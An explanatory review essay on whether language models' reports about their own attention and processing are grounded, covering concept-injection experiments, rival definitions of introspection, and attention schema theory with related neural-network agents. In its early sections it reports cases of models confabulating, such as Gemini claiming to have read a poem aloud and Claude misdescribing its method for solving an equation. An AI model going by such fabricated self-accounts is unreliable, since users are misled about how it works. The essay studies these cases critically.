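# Can language models' reports about their own attention and processing be grounded or tested?

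## What it means for a report about one's own processing to be grounded

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. When asked about itself, it will describe what it noticed, weighed or concentrated on. In humans, the capacity to observe and describe one's own mental processes is called introspection. Philosophers and psychologists still dispute what introspection is, as Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) recounts, and in the past few years researchers have begun to ask whether language models have anything like it. Much of the recent work deliberately changes a model's internal state and checks whether the model's description of itself changes too. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of such experiments and called the results "fairly messy".

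Suppose a user asks a model to translate "He left the bank and walked down to the river" into French, then asks what it concentrated on. The model answers, "I focused on the word 'bank'." This is a self-report, a sentence in which a system describes its own states or processing. Suppose the report is true, meaning that the network's computation depended more on "bank" than on any other word while it produced the translation. The report could be true for four different reasons, and how much it reveals about the network depends on the reason.

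### Four routes to a true sentence

A report may be a readout, meaning that the state it describes shaped its words. For example, some quantity in the network is large because the computation is drawing on "bank", and that quantity makes the answer "bank" more likely and "river" less likely. If the network had drawn mostly on "river", the answer would have been "river".

The network may instead keep a simplified model of its own processing, which represents "bank" as the current object of focus, and its report may describe that model. Such a self-model can correctly identify what the network is focusing on while misrepresenting how the focusing works, much as an underground map can show the right stations but distort the distances between them. Attention schema theory, a proposal about the human brain, holds that people's reports of their own attention arise this way.

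Inference needs no access to anything internal. "Bank" is the only word in the line with two common meanings, and a translator has to choose between them. A model can therefore work out from the text alone that the difficulty lay there, and so could a reader who knew nothing about the network.

A report can also be learned talk, which a model produces simply because it has absorbed a great deal of human writing. People who have just translated an ambiguous word say things like "I focused on the word 'bank'", and a model can say the same because they do. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing.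 Learned talk can be true, but only by luck. In a case described by Scientific American, Anthropic's model Claude said it had solved an equation by the textbook method when it had internally used a different one.

Training can also store facts about the model itself. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* gives the example of a model that developers have trained to take risks. The model may learn to produce the sentence "I am risk-seeking" along with the habit, and would keep producing it even if the habit vanished. The same post compares this to a reader of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* who correctly guesses that he is using the availability heuristic (judging how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind). He guesses this because he knows that people generally use it, not because he has noticed himself doing so.

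A report is grounded when it is accurate because the state it describes helped to cause it. Readouts and self-models produce grounded reports, while learned talk produces confabulation, a sincere-sounding account of one's own processing that did not come from access to that processing. The definitions below differ on whether reports produced by inference are grounded.

All four routes can produce the same sentence, so we need experiments, not just transcripts, to tell them apart. If someone shifts the network's focus without changing the text, the answer will change if it comes from a readout or a self-model, but not if it comes from inference or learned talk. If an outsider who sees only the text can identify the model's focus as accurately as the model does, inference would be enough to explain the model's accuracy. Telling a readout from a self-model is harder, because both follow the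 state. A self-model should make its own errors of simplification, and the network should also use it for something besides reporting, such as controlling the processing it summarises.

### Inside the network

Shifting the focus without changing the text requires intervening in the network while it runs. A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers called the input embedding, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The vector at each token position is a running total of the layers' results, which researchers call the residual stream. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, in proportions (the attention weights) that the network computes anew for each text.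 The values inside the network while it processes an input are its activations. They vary with the text, while the network's parameters stay fixed after training.

After its last layer, the network turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely token. By the time the model produces "I focused on the word", the translation is over, and all that remains of it is the visible text and the activations at earlier positions, which attention heads can still use. The model can infer what it focused on from the text alone, but a readout of its earlier processing has to go through those activations.

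In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers reward answers that people rate as helpful and polite, and correct answers to problems that a computer can check. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that this training gives a model little reason to learn to introspect. The word "I" in pretraining text nearly always refers to somebody else, so connecting it with the model's own activations would not improve its predictions. Post-training adds little, on this view, because a model can judge its own line of reasoning fruitless in the same way it would judge a stranger's. This is an argument about what to expect, and the essay grants that a mechanism for noticing odd combinations of concepts could help a model solve problems.

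Researchers examine activations with linear probes. A probe takes a vector *h*, computes a weighted sum *w·h + b*, and outputs yes if the result is positive; the experimenter fits *w* and *b* to labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, though the network may not use it. If the experimenter fits the probe to the input embeddings, before any layer has processed them, the probe measures how much of the answer was already in the words.

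To change a model's state, the experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream, replacing *h* with *h + αv*, where *v* represents a concept and *α* sets the strength. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made a vector for capital letters by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. In concept injection, the experimenter adds such a vector and then asks the model about its state. This method is useful because the experimenter knows what the state is, having put it there.

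A report can change after an intervention without being grounded. If researchers inject the vector for "bread" and ask the model what it is thinking about, it may answer "bread" because the vector directly makes that word more likely in the output. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* calls this *causal bypassing*, which occurs when the intervention produces an accurate report by a path that does not pass through the state the report describes. Lindsey addressed this by asking the model whether anything had been injected at all, since a vector for "bread" has no obvious tendency to produce a "yes".

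### Hits and false alarms

Testing answers to a yes-or-no question like that requires counting both hits (a yes on a trial with an injection) and false alarms (a yes on a trial without one). The first three rows below are hypothetical, and the last is Lindsey's result for Claude Opus 4.1 at the best layer and strength.

| Who answers | Hits per 100 injections | False alarms per 100 controls | Difference |
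|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always answers yes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A model that answers at random | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A model eager to answer yes | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20 | 0 | about 20 |

The bottom two rows have the same difference, but a yes from Opus 4.1 is much stronger evidence of an injection than a yes from the eager model. With equal numbers of injection and control trials, the eager model's yes is right 60% of the time, while Opus 4.1 gave no false yes in its 100 controls. Lindsey's count also required more than a yes, since the model had to name the concept correctly and notice the injection before mentioning it. Models that had only been through pretraining behaved more like the eager model. They often claimed an injection when there was none, and their net score was no better than zero.

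The wording of a prompt can change both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) added accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Hits rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. If the new wording had merely made the model more likely to say yes, false alarms should have risen more.

### Rival definitions of introspection

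Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. The elephant poem doesn't meet this definition. Their example of a report that does is Gemini's judgment of its own temperature setting. They had Gemini write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, and answered LOW. At a high setting it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love, and answered HIGH. The temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer, so a causal process links the setting to the report, even though it runs through text that anyone could read.

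Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a causal link between an internal state and a report of it is not enough for introspection. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the reading when he wakes, his fever causes him to report correctly that he has one, but nobody would call this introspection. They instead define introspection as a process that yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They reran the temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences and a judgment of whether the sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the real setting, and they judged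 their own temperature no better than they judged that of other models.

Song and colleagues ask for a form of privileged access, meaning information about a system's states that an outsider with the same inputs and outputs lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which people can usually detect without observing their own behavior.

Lindsey sets four criteria, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since adopted. *Accuracy* means that the description is correct. *Grounding* means that the description depends causally on what it describes, so that if the thing described had been different, the description would have been too. A model that calls itself a transformer because it was trained to say so is accurate but not grounded. *Internality* means that this causal influence does not pass through the model's own earlier output,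 which excludes the temperature case. *Metacognitive representation* means that the network registers the fact about its state before or while putting it into words. To illustrate this last criterion, Lindsey imagines stimulating neurons that drive a model to say "love" and asking it what it is thinking about. The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The sentence is true, but nothing in the network had registered a thought about love. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence on this criterion.

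Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two requirements for introspection: privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states beyond what the input alone provides, and second-order computation. A first-order representation stands for something in the task or the world, such as the riverside sense of "bank", while a higher-order representation stands for another internal state of the same system. Using internal states is not enough, because every layer of a transformer takes them as input. A model that classifies film reviews, for example, reads out its own representation of sentiment, but this is not considered introspection. Reliability is not enough either, since a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector grows too long could reliably detect interventions without representing anything as a state of the system. Singh and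 colleagues would consider the evidence better if the internal feature generalised across different kinds of abnormality, if the network also used it elsewhere, such as in hedging an answer, and if it could be separated from its usual cue, for example by staying inactive when a vector was long but there had been no intervention.

Here is how the definitions treat "I focused on the word 'bank'", given that it is true:

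| Route | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | yes | only if it beats cheap guessing | no, if the state merely pushes out the word | no |
| Self-model | yes | only if it beats cheap guessing | yes | yes, if the text alone would not give the answer |
| Inference | depends on the text used | no | no | no |
| Learned talk | no | no | no | no |

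Whether an inferred report meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition depends on what the model inferred it from. If the model reasoned from the French it had just written, and its focus on "bank" had affected that French, then the focus helped cause the report and the definition is met. If it reasoned only from the ambiguity of the English word, the ambiguity caused both the focus and the report, and neither caused the other. If models always focus on the ambiguous word, an observer who guesses that word will always be right, so even a perfect readout will fail Song and colleagues' test. A fair test therefore needs sentences where an observer can't tell from the text which word the model focuses on.

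Which definition matters depends on what one wants from the report. Someone who hopes to learn about a network by asking it needs its reports to have Song and colleagues' advantage over outsiders, since otherwise an outsider could answer just as well. Grounding matters for trusting reports in unfamiliar situations, where stored facts about the model may no longer hold. The alarm that goes off when a vector grows too long would be useful for both purposes, so second-order computation matters less to whether a report is useful than to what sort of process the network contains.

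*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection differently, as hidden reasoning over a model's own policy, meaning its dispositions to respond one way or another. This definition fits a report like "I would translate it as *rive*" better than one like "I focused on 'bank'". Lindsey would rather call this self-modelling.

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that accounts like Comșa and Shanahan's capture only self-monitoring, which many systems that plainly don't introspect also do. For Zakharova, introspection requires a lasting subject that cannot be mistaken about whose state it is describing. If a second model is given the transcript after the first has translated the "bank" sentence, it may well say "I focused on the word 'bank'" about work it never did. Comșa and Shanahan recognized this problem and kept each of their tests within a single response. Whether or not the objection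 rules out introspection in language models, it suggests a useful check. If the second model gives the same report as the first, the report probably depends little on the first model's activations.

Whether a report is accurate and what caused it are separate questions from whether the system has experiences. Comșa and Shanahan distinguish the felt character of the states that people introspect from the cognitive work of reporting on them, and confine their definition to the latter. Lindsey suggests that injection results could arguably bear on access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and speech, but do not bear directly on phenomenal consciousness, or raw subjective experience. We can at least imagine grounded reports without experience of the states reported. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a person with "introspective blindsight", who reliably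 guesses what is going on in their own mind but feels none of it.

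## Attention schema theory: how a brain comes to model its own attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues at Princeton University have been developing attention schema theory since 2011 to explain why people say they are aware of things. The theory proposes that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema, and that people describe the contents of this model when they say what they are aware of. It gives a reason why a system would build a self-model and predicts which mistakes the resulting self-reports should contain.

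### Attention and its control

The senses deliver far more information than the brain can process in depth. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) treats attention as a competition among the brain's signals. When someone attends to an apple on a cluttered table, the signals representing the apple suppress those representing the other objects and have more influence on memory, decisions and movement. Psychologists call it exogenous attention when a signal wins by its own strength, as a bright flash can, and endogenous attention when the person's current task strengthens some signals and weakens others.

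The central argument for a schema comes from control engineering, where a controller generally does better with a model of the thing it controls. The brain controls the body using a body schema, a constantly updated model of the body's shape and position. Graziano and Webb describe what happens when this model goes wrong. If something pushes a person's hand towards a cup and the body schema does not register the push, the person will reach too far and may knock the cup over. A person with a numb arm hidden from view can still move it, but has trouble aiming it or holding it steady.

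Attention poses a similar problem, because a flash can pull it off its target much as a shove moves an arm. To correct for the pull, the brain needs information about where attention is now, how it tends to move and what it does. The same information would help predict behavior. A dieter who understands how attention works will not stand next to the dessert tray all evening, and someone on safari who sees a lion attending to them will get back in the car.

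Graziano and Webb conclude that the brain is "almost certain" to have an attention schema, but their argument shows only that a schema would be useful. Some control needs no model, as when a thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the room, so experiments are needed to determine whether the brain uses one for attention.

### What the schema keeps and what it drops

The body schema represents how the limbs are arranged, but not where the muscles attach to the bones, because the brain can move an arm without that information. When someone attends to an apple, the attention schema would likewise represent that attention is on the apple and that people can remember and act on what they attend to, but not the neurons, synapses and competition among signals. Graziano and Webb compare this to color. The apple reflects a complicated mixture of wavelengths, which the visual system reduces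 to the single property "red".

According to the theory, a person can say "I am aware of the apple" only if the brain links three pieces of information: a representation of the apple, a model of the self, and the schema's representation of the attention that connects them. The schema is a higher-order representation because it represents attention. With only the representation of the apple, the person could report that it is red and round, but would have no basis for saying anything about awareness. *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness* (Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues, 2020) stresses that things do not become conscious by entering the schema. The apple's color stays in the visual system, and the schema adds the information that the person is aware of it. Higher cognition, including whatever produces speech, can draw on this combined representation but not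 on the competition among neurons.

The schema contains nothing about physical mechanism, so people whose speech draws on it will describe something with no mechanism. They will say they have an inner grasp of the apple, somewhere in the head, that has no parts or edges but lets them think about the apple and reach for it. They are right that a selective process is going on and right about its target, but wrong about what kind of process it is. More careful introspection won't correct the mistake. *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* (Graziano, 2019) argues that introspecting means consulting the brain's internal data, and that a brain cannot determine from those data that its claims are the product of computation.

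*Consciousness and the attention schema* (Graziano, 2020) distinguishes between what the brain physically has, what its models represent, and what higher cognition thinks. A self-report can be wrong because the attention schema misrepresents attention or because the person misinterprets the schema. It can also be grounded in one respect and mistaken in another. Suppose a human translator says "my mind seized on the word 'bank'". If attention to "bank" set the state of the schema, and the schema shaped the sentence, then the report is grounded with respect to the word but mistaken about the process, because nothing in the translator's head seized anything. An experiment on self-reports therefore has to specify whether it is testing the reported target of attention or the description of the process.

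### Predicted errors

If awareness is a model of attention, the two should usually agree but occasionally differ, as the body schema and the body do. Graziano and Webb expect the usual error to be attention without awareness, in which the brain attends to something but the schema fails to register it, and the person sincerely denies having seen anything. They cite a patient with blindsight, a condition in which people report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can still guess correctly about what is there. Directing attention to a spot in the blind region improved the patient's performance there, although the patient remained unaware of anything at that spot. Graziano and Webb consider the opposite error, in which the schema registers attention to something that is getting none, less likely to show up in reports, because a signal that has lost the competition for attention has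 little influence on speech.

Many theories allow attention without awareness, but attention schema theory makes the more distinctive prediction that attention will be harder to control when the schema fails to represent it. Graziano and Webb point to an experiment by McCormick in which a cue on one side of a screen meant that the target would probably appear on the other. People who were aware of the cue could shift their attention to the opposite side, but when they were unaware of it, their attention stayed where the cue had been. In an experiment by Tsushima and colleagues, moving dots interfered most with a letter task when the motion was too weak for people to notice. This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of global workspace theory, which treats awareness as the result of a signal becoming strong enough to reach systems throughout the brain. On that view, an unnoticed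 distractor should get less attention than a noticed one.

### Cues that people did and did not see

Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, tested the prediction about control in three experiments. In the first, 75 people looked at the center of a screen while a white spot flashed for about 50 milliseconds on the left, on the right or not at all. White rings then appeared on both sides, followed by a slightly tilted line through one of them, and the participants pressed a key to show which way it leaned. The spot did not predict where the line would appear. But people respond faster at a place they are already attending to, so the experimenters could measure attention to the spot as

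*attention = average response time on the opposite side − average response time on the same side.*

The rings also served to hide the spot. People reported seeing the spot on 30% of trials when the rings followed it immediately, and on 80% when the rings followed after a gap of 50 milliseconds. They also reported a spot on 11% of the trials that had none.

The spot drew similar amounts of attention on average whether or not people saw it. With the gap, attention stayed roughly level over the first 600 milliseconds. Without the gap, attention rose and fell, and at 270 milliseconds it was greater than when the spot was visible. The pattern was almost unchanged when the analysis included only trials where people's answers matched the intended condition, which excluded the 30% of "unseen" spots that people had seen.

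In the second experiment, Webb and colleagues recruited 75 new people and stopped asking about the spot, which made it irrelevant to the task. Attention normally withdraws from an irrelevant stimulus and then briefly avoids it, an automatic effect called inhibition of return. This happened 485 milliseconds after the spots with a gap, but not after those without one. Since nobody reported what they had seen, the experimenters relied on the timing of the rings to separate seen from unseen spots.

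The dot in the third experiment was a single dark pixel, close to the limit of visibility, shown at one of two contrasts. Twenty-six people identified a letter that appeared immediately afterwards, then rated how confident they were that they had seen a dot. Higher contrast increased attention to the dot much more when people were sure there had been no dot than when they were sure they had seen one.

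We would expect these results from a controller that has lost its model. Attention became less steady, withdrew less readily from irrelevant things and was more easily affected by outside influences. But other explanations are possible. In the first two experiments, the timing of the rings differed between the visible and hidden spots, which might have affected attention directly. The third experiment avoids this problem because people sometimes saw and sometimes missed the same dots.

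Webb and colleagues also consider whether people who see a stimulus can decide how much attention to give it. They reply that inhibition of return is automatic, and that the third experiment measured attention only 50 milliseconds after the dot appeared, presumably too soon for a decision. The timing argument is not decisive, because the letters stayed on the screen for a second, so later processing could still have affected how quickly people responded.

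Wilterson and colleagues tested the role of conscious decisions more directly. They flashed a ring at one of ten places on a screen, and half a second later a tilted line appeared either at the same place or one step to the left or right. For each participant, 70% of the lines appeared on one particular side of the ring. The ring itself could draw people's attention, and people could also learn to shift their attention towards the likely side. The experimenters varied whether people knew the rule and whether they could see the ring.

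| Condition | People | Pull towards the ring | Shift to the likely side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the ring, knew the rule | 28 | 7.3 ms | 8.9 ms |
| Saw the ring, did not know the rule | 25 | 13.8 ms | 10.4 ms |
| Did not see the ring or know the rule | 27 | 7.4 ms | 3.8 ms (not significant) |
| Same, last 100 of 600 trials | 36 | – | 10.7 ms |

People who saw the ring but did not know the rule still shifted their attention to the likely side. They had learned this without realising it, so it can't have been a deliberate strategy. When the ring was invisible, it still attracted attention, but the shift to the likely side was too small to distinguish from zero. Wilterson and colleagues had predicted this combination. To move attention sideways from the ring, the brain needs to register that attention is on the ring, which in their theory means that the person is aware of it. The task does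 not require the brain to control any attention to the rule, so people need not be aware of the rule.

The evidence that the shift depends on seeing the ring is weaker than it looks in the table. One result was significant and the other was not, but that does not establish that they differ. The difference between them is 6.7 milliseconds, with a standard error of about 5.2 based on the published standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The experimenters also hid the ring by changing it from red to black, so color varied along with visibility. And after 500 trials with an invisible ring, people developed a shift as large as the one with a visible ring. Wilterson and colleagues suggest that the brain may have a fast way of learning that uses the schema and a slow one that does not, though they consider the evidence for this only suggestive. If they are right, awareness of the cue speeds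 up learning but isn't necessary for it.

Their final experiment tested whether people learn a general rule or a separate habit for each location. Forty-four people trained with visible rings at 16 places and then saw rings at six new ones. At first they showed a shift of 13.7 milliseconds at the new places too, but it disappeared as they saw more rings there that predicted nothing. Researchers who study arm movements have treated this kind of generalisation as evidence for an internal model. The generalisation makes purely local habits unlikely, although a system could presumably learn "look slightly to the right of the ring" without a model of attention.

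### The beam from other people's eyes

According to the theory, people also use an attention schema to keep track of what others are attending to. Guterstam, Kean and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit model of other people’s visual attention as an invisible, force-carrying beam*, looked for signs that this model is physically wrong. They showed people a paper tube standing on a table, with a man's face looking at it from one side, and asked how far the tube could tilt before it fell. If gaze exerted a force, it would help to hold up a tube leaning towards the face and help to topple one leaning away. The experimenters therefore calculated

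*D = estimated tipping angle towards the face − estimated tipping angle away from the face.*

Among 147 people online, *D* averaged 0.64° when the man's eyes were open and 0.15° when he wore a blindfold. Only the first figure differed significantly from zero. A bias of that size corresponds to a push of about a hundredth of a newton, comparable to a faint breeze. No participant guessed what the experiment was about, and in a larger survey only about 5% said vision involves something leaving the eyes. In smaller laboratory experiments, there was no significant bias when the head faced away from the tube, when people believed the man was looking past the tube at the wall, or when they believed the tube was made of concrete.

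In *The issue of how to report the statistics* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman criticised the analysis. Guterstam and colleagues had tested each condition against zero, but not whether the bias was larger with open eyes than with covered ones. When another blog raised the same point earlier, Guterstam had replied that the team predicted an effect with open eyes and none with covered eyes, and tested each prediction separately. Gelman rejected this defence, arguing that a hypothesis should be about the underlying pattern in the population, not about whether a result reaches significance. The comparison matters because the blindfold is meant to show that the bias depends on the man's gaze and not just on the presence of a face. The experiment with the wall has the same problem, since its two groups of 15 differed by 0.51°, with a standard error of about 0.49°.

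A larger replication supports the effect but suggests it is smaller. In *What drives the magnitude of perceived forces emanating from eyes*, a poster at a student symposium, Pan and Gage report that more than 500 participants responded differently to sighted and blindfolded faces, with a bias of 0.24°. Motion aftereffects provide further evidence. After watching something move, people are slower and less accurate at judging motion in the same direction. *A motion aftereffect from viewing other people's gaze* (2024) found such an effect after people looked at still pictures of someone gazing at an object, and *Motion aftereffects from viewing another’s gaze* (2026) found that it was confined to the line of sight.

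Together, these studies make a reasonable case that people have an unconscious and physically false model of other people's gaze. The theory can explain self-reports, though, only if people model their own attention in a similar way. Wilterson and colleagues note that parts of the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, are active when people judge what others are aware of and are also associated with people's reports of their own awareness. But the region contains many overlapping networks, so this is only indirect evidence that people use the same model for themselves and others.

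### Awareness and talk about awareness

Many people object that the theory explains why we say we are aware, but not why we are aware. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (2026), identify this as the main criticism of functionalist theories, which explain the mind by what its parts do. We can imagine a machine that has an attention schema and insists it has an inner grasp of an apple, but feels nothing.

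Graziano starts his reply from the premise that everything people think and claim about themselves, including their conviction that they have a non-physical inner experience, derives from information in their brains. If the schema accounts for that conviction, he thinks nothing is left to explain. A critic can respond that he wrongly assumes experience is only something we are convinced we have. They disagree about whether a complete explanation of our beliefs about experience would leave anything unexplained, and no experiment on attention seems likely to settle that.

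This places Graziano close to illusionism, the view that experience lacks the special properties it seems to have, and that science should explain why it seems to have them. He accepts that his theory belongs to this tradition, but according to PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, a summary of a podcast interview, he prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion". Unlike a mirage, which may correspond to nothing, a caricature is a distorted picture of a real person.

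A narrower objection, from a contributor to *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* (2021), is that infants seem to have some experience of themselves before they could have the autobiographical part of the self-model that Graziano describes. The theory could perhaps accommodate this if a simple model of the body were enough for the earliest forms of awareness.

### Graziano on language models

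In the same interview, which was online by March 2026, Graziano discussed whether current language models are conscious. According to PRISM, he thinks they have part of what is needed, notably in how they represent concepts, but lack the stable models of themselves that human brains build automatically. This was his opinion, not an experimental result. The difference is like that between knowing some anatomy and knowing where one's arm is. A language model can explain attention because it has absorbed a great deal of writing about it, but an attention schema would have to track the model's own attention as it changed. Later sections cover a study of language models that Graziano co-authored and small networks that other researchers built with an explicit attention schema.

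Normandale and colleagues propose a way to look for an attention schema. Researchers would first search a network for an internal variable that appears to represent its attention, then alter it and see what changes. If only the self-reports changed, the variable might play no part in controlling attention. If the network also began to prioritise different information, in the way researchers would predict from the alteration, that would be evidence of a self-model the network uses for both control and report.

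## Artificial agents built with a model of their own attention

Researchers can easily build an attention schema into an artificial agent, remove it, and measure what the agent can no longer do. Nobody can remove a person's attention schema, assuming people have one.

### Catching a ball with a spotlight

Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small neural network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. In each game, a ball falls through a 10-by-10 pixel grid in ten steps, and the agent tries to catch it with a paddle on the bottom row. The ball moves diagonally at first and then drops straight down, so its early path does not reveal where it will land.

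The ball is a black pixel, but nearly every other pixel also has a 50% chance of being black at each step. The noise is absent only from the paddle's row and from a movable 3×3 window, the attention spotlight. The spotlight starts on the ball, and after that the agent has to keep it there. One step of the game works like this:

1. The network receives 200 pixels. Half are the noisy view. The other half are a second grid, blank except for a 3×3 black square at the spotlight's current position. This second grid is the attention schema, and it contains nothing about the ball. The network also receives the frames from earlier in the game.
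2. The network estimates how much reward each possible move would bring. Nobody has told it how the spotlight moves or what the spotlight does. Any prediction about attention, such as that a move down and to the right will keep the ball in view, has to come from training and is implicit in the network's parameters.
3. The network selects a move for the spotlight, one step in any of eight directions, and a move for the paddle, left or right.
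4. The game carries out both moves and redraws both grids. The agent gains 0.5 points if the ball is in the spotlight and loses 0.5 if it is not. At the end, a catch earns 2 points and a miss costs 2.

After 150,000 practice games, five agents averaged about 3.5 out of 5 points for tracking and 0.8 out of 2 for catching. Successes and failures count equally, so

*success rate = (1 + score / maximum score) / 2.*

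The agents kept the ball in the spotlight on about 85% of steps and caught about 70% of the balls. A paddle that ignored the ball would catch 30%.

Wilterson and Graziano then blanked the second grid. Agents that had trained with it immediately did much worse. Agents that trained without it from the start reached only about 0.4 points for tracking, or 54% of steps. Without the schema, an agent has to find its spotlight by looking for a patch of the view with unusually little noise. If it guesses wrong and moves the spotlight off the ball, the ball becomes one black pixel among about forty, and the agent has little to help it move the spotlight back.

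The agents may have failed because they had lost information they needed. Wilterson and Graziano reply that the clean patch still reveals the spotlight's position. For a single frame, this is only partly right. A 3×3 patch of pure noise has a 2% chance of containing at most one black pixel, and the grid has several dozen such patches, so false candidates are common. Earlier frames should usually show which candidate is correct, since the spotlight moves only one step at a time. The experiment is good evidence that a small network learns much more easily from an explicit display of its attention than from similar information buried in noise. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network, or more training, might have succeeded without the display.

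The display was also always right, which makes it more like a gauge than the simplified and fallible model that the theory describes.

### A schema the agent had to learn

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) used the same game but disconnected the second grid from the spotlight. The black square still started at the spotlight's position, but the agent now moved it separately and could use it for any purpose or ignore it. They also removed the memory of earlier frames. The table shows their rewards as success rates, calculated with the formula above.

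| Agent | Ball in spotlight | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a square it could move freely | 97% | 93% |
| Same agent, square moved at random | 62% | 49% |
| Same agent, square removed | 40% | 28% |
| Trained without a square | 45% | 29% |
| Trained with an exact copy of the spotlight's position | 97% | 94% |

Piefke and colleagues consider moving the square at random a fairer test than removing it, because the agent never saw an empty grid in training. By either test, the agent had come to depend on the square.

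To test what the square represented, Piefke and colleagues trained separate networks to identify which of 64 positions the spotlight was in. These networks were right 60% of the time from the noisy view, 61% from the square, and 81% from both. They were still right 40% of the time from a randomly moving square, because it started where the spotlight did and both moved down one row per step. The agent had thus learned to make the square more informative without making it an exact copy of the spotlight. The square added information to the view, and the agent controlled its attention as well as it did with an exact copy. The researchers suggest that if human schemas are similarly partial, people's awareness may be too. A report based on this square alone would often be wrong about where the agent's attention was, even though the agent controlled its attention almost perfectly.

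The square mattered most when the noise was moderate. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was obvious without a schema, and randomising the square barely hurt performance. Even then, the square carried more information about the spotlight than a randomly moving square would have. So the separate networks could find information about attention that the agent hardly used.

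The evidence about noise comes from one agent at each of five noise levels. Because the agent had no memory, it could also use the square to store information between steps, which might account for part of the square's value. Piefke and colleagues acknowledge that a memory or a larger network could reduce the need for a schema. They also chose the square and its three possible moves, so the agent learned to use a schema without having to invent one.

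### Schemas for transformer-style attention

A spotlight on a grid is very different from the attention heads of a transformer. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) gave teams of agents transformer-style attention over patches of an image and compared five designs. Four of the five designs combined attention with a recurrent network, which carries a running state from one step to the next. In three of those four, the recurrent network came before attention, after it or alongside it.

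The recurrent network modeled attention only in the fifth version. It predicted the vector *h* that attention would produce, and training reduced the squared error *(h′ − h)²* of its prediction *h′*. The network also controlled attention through a mask of ones and zeros, where a zero switched off the corresponding attention score.

The teams played one game in which they had to keep wandering ghosts out of view and another in which two agents cleaned a maze together. The fifth design did best in both, but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantages "marginal". Among variants of the design, masking attention itself worked better than masking the agent's actions or the output of attention. However, an agent that based its decisions on the predicted *h′* instead of the real *h* also did well.

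Normandale and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that building the theory into networks has consistently improved cooperation. The ball-catching agents had nobody to cooperate with, and the gains in Liu and colleagues' games were small.

Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, tried a different kind of schema. Their module compresses a transformer's attention scores into a limited set of learned codes, reconstructs the scores from the codes, and adds the result to the originals. The benefits varied widely. The module raised accuracy from 79% to 97% in a network that had to judge either whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle or whether most of the dots were in the upper half. On a set of eye-disease tasks, the best version improved accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. In DistilBERT, a small language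 model, the gains ranged from almost nothing to nearly four points, and some were not statistically significant. Compression can help a network by filtering out noise, whether or not the codes function as a self-model, so better accuracy is weak evidence that this module is a schema in the theory's sense.

### Being easier to read

According to the theory, people also use a schema to follow other people's attention. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) adapted Liu and colleagues' fifth design to classify pictures, for example as golf balls or garbage trucks. Networks with a schema were also trained to predict their own attention, which made up 5% of their training objective. The researchers then recorded the attention scores of one network, the sender, and scrambled half of the records. Another network, the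 receiver, learned from labelled examples to tell real records from scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema helped the receiver, but it helped much more when the sender had one. Having a schema did not significantly affect how well networks classified pictures or learned a second picture task, which suggests that the benefit was specific to attention.

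The mask complicates this interpretation because the schema networks' records contained zeros wherever it had switched attention off, and scrambling may be easier to detect in such records. The networks without a schema had neither the mask nor the self-prediction, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

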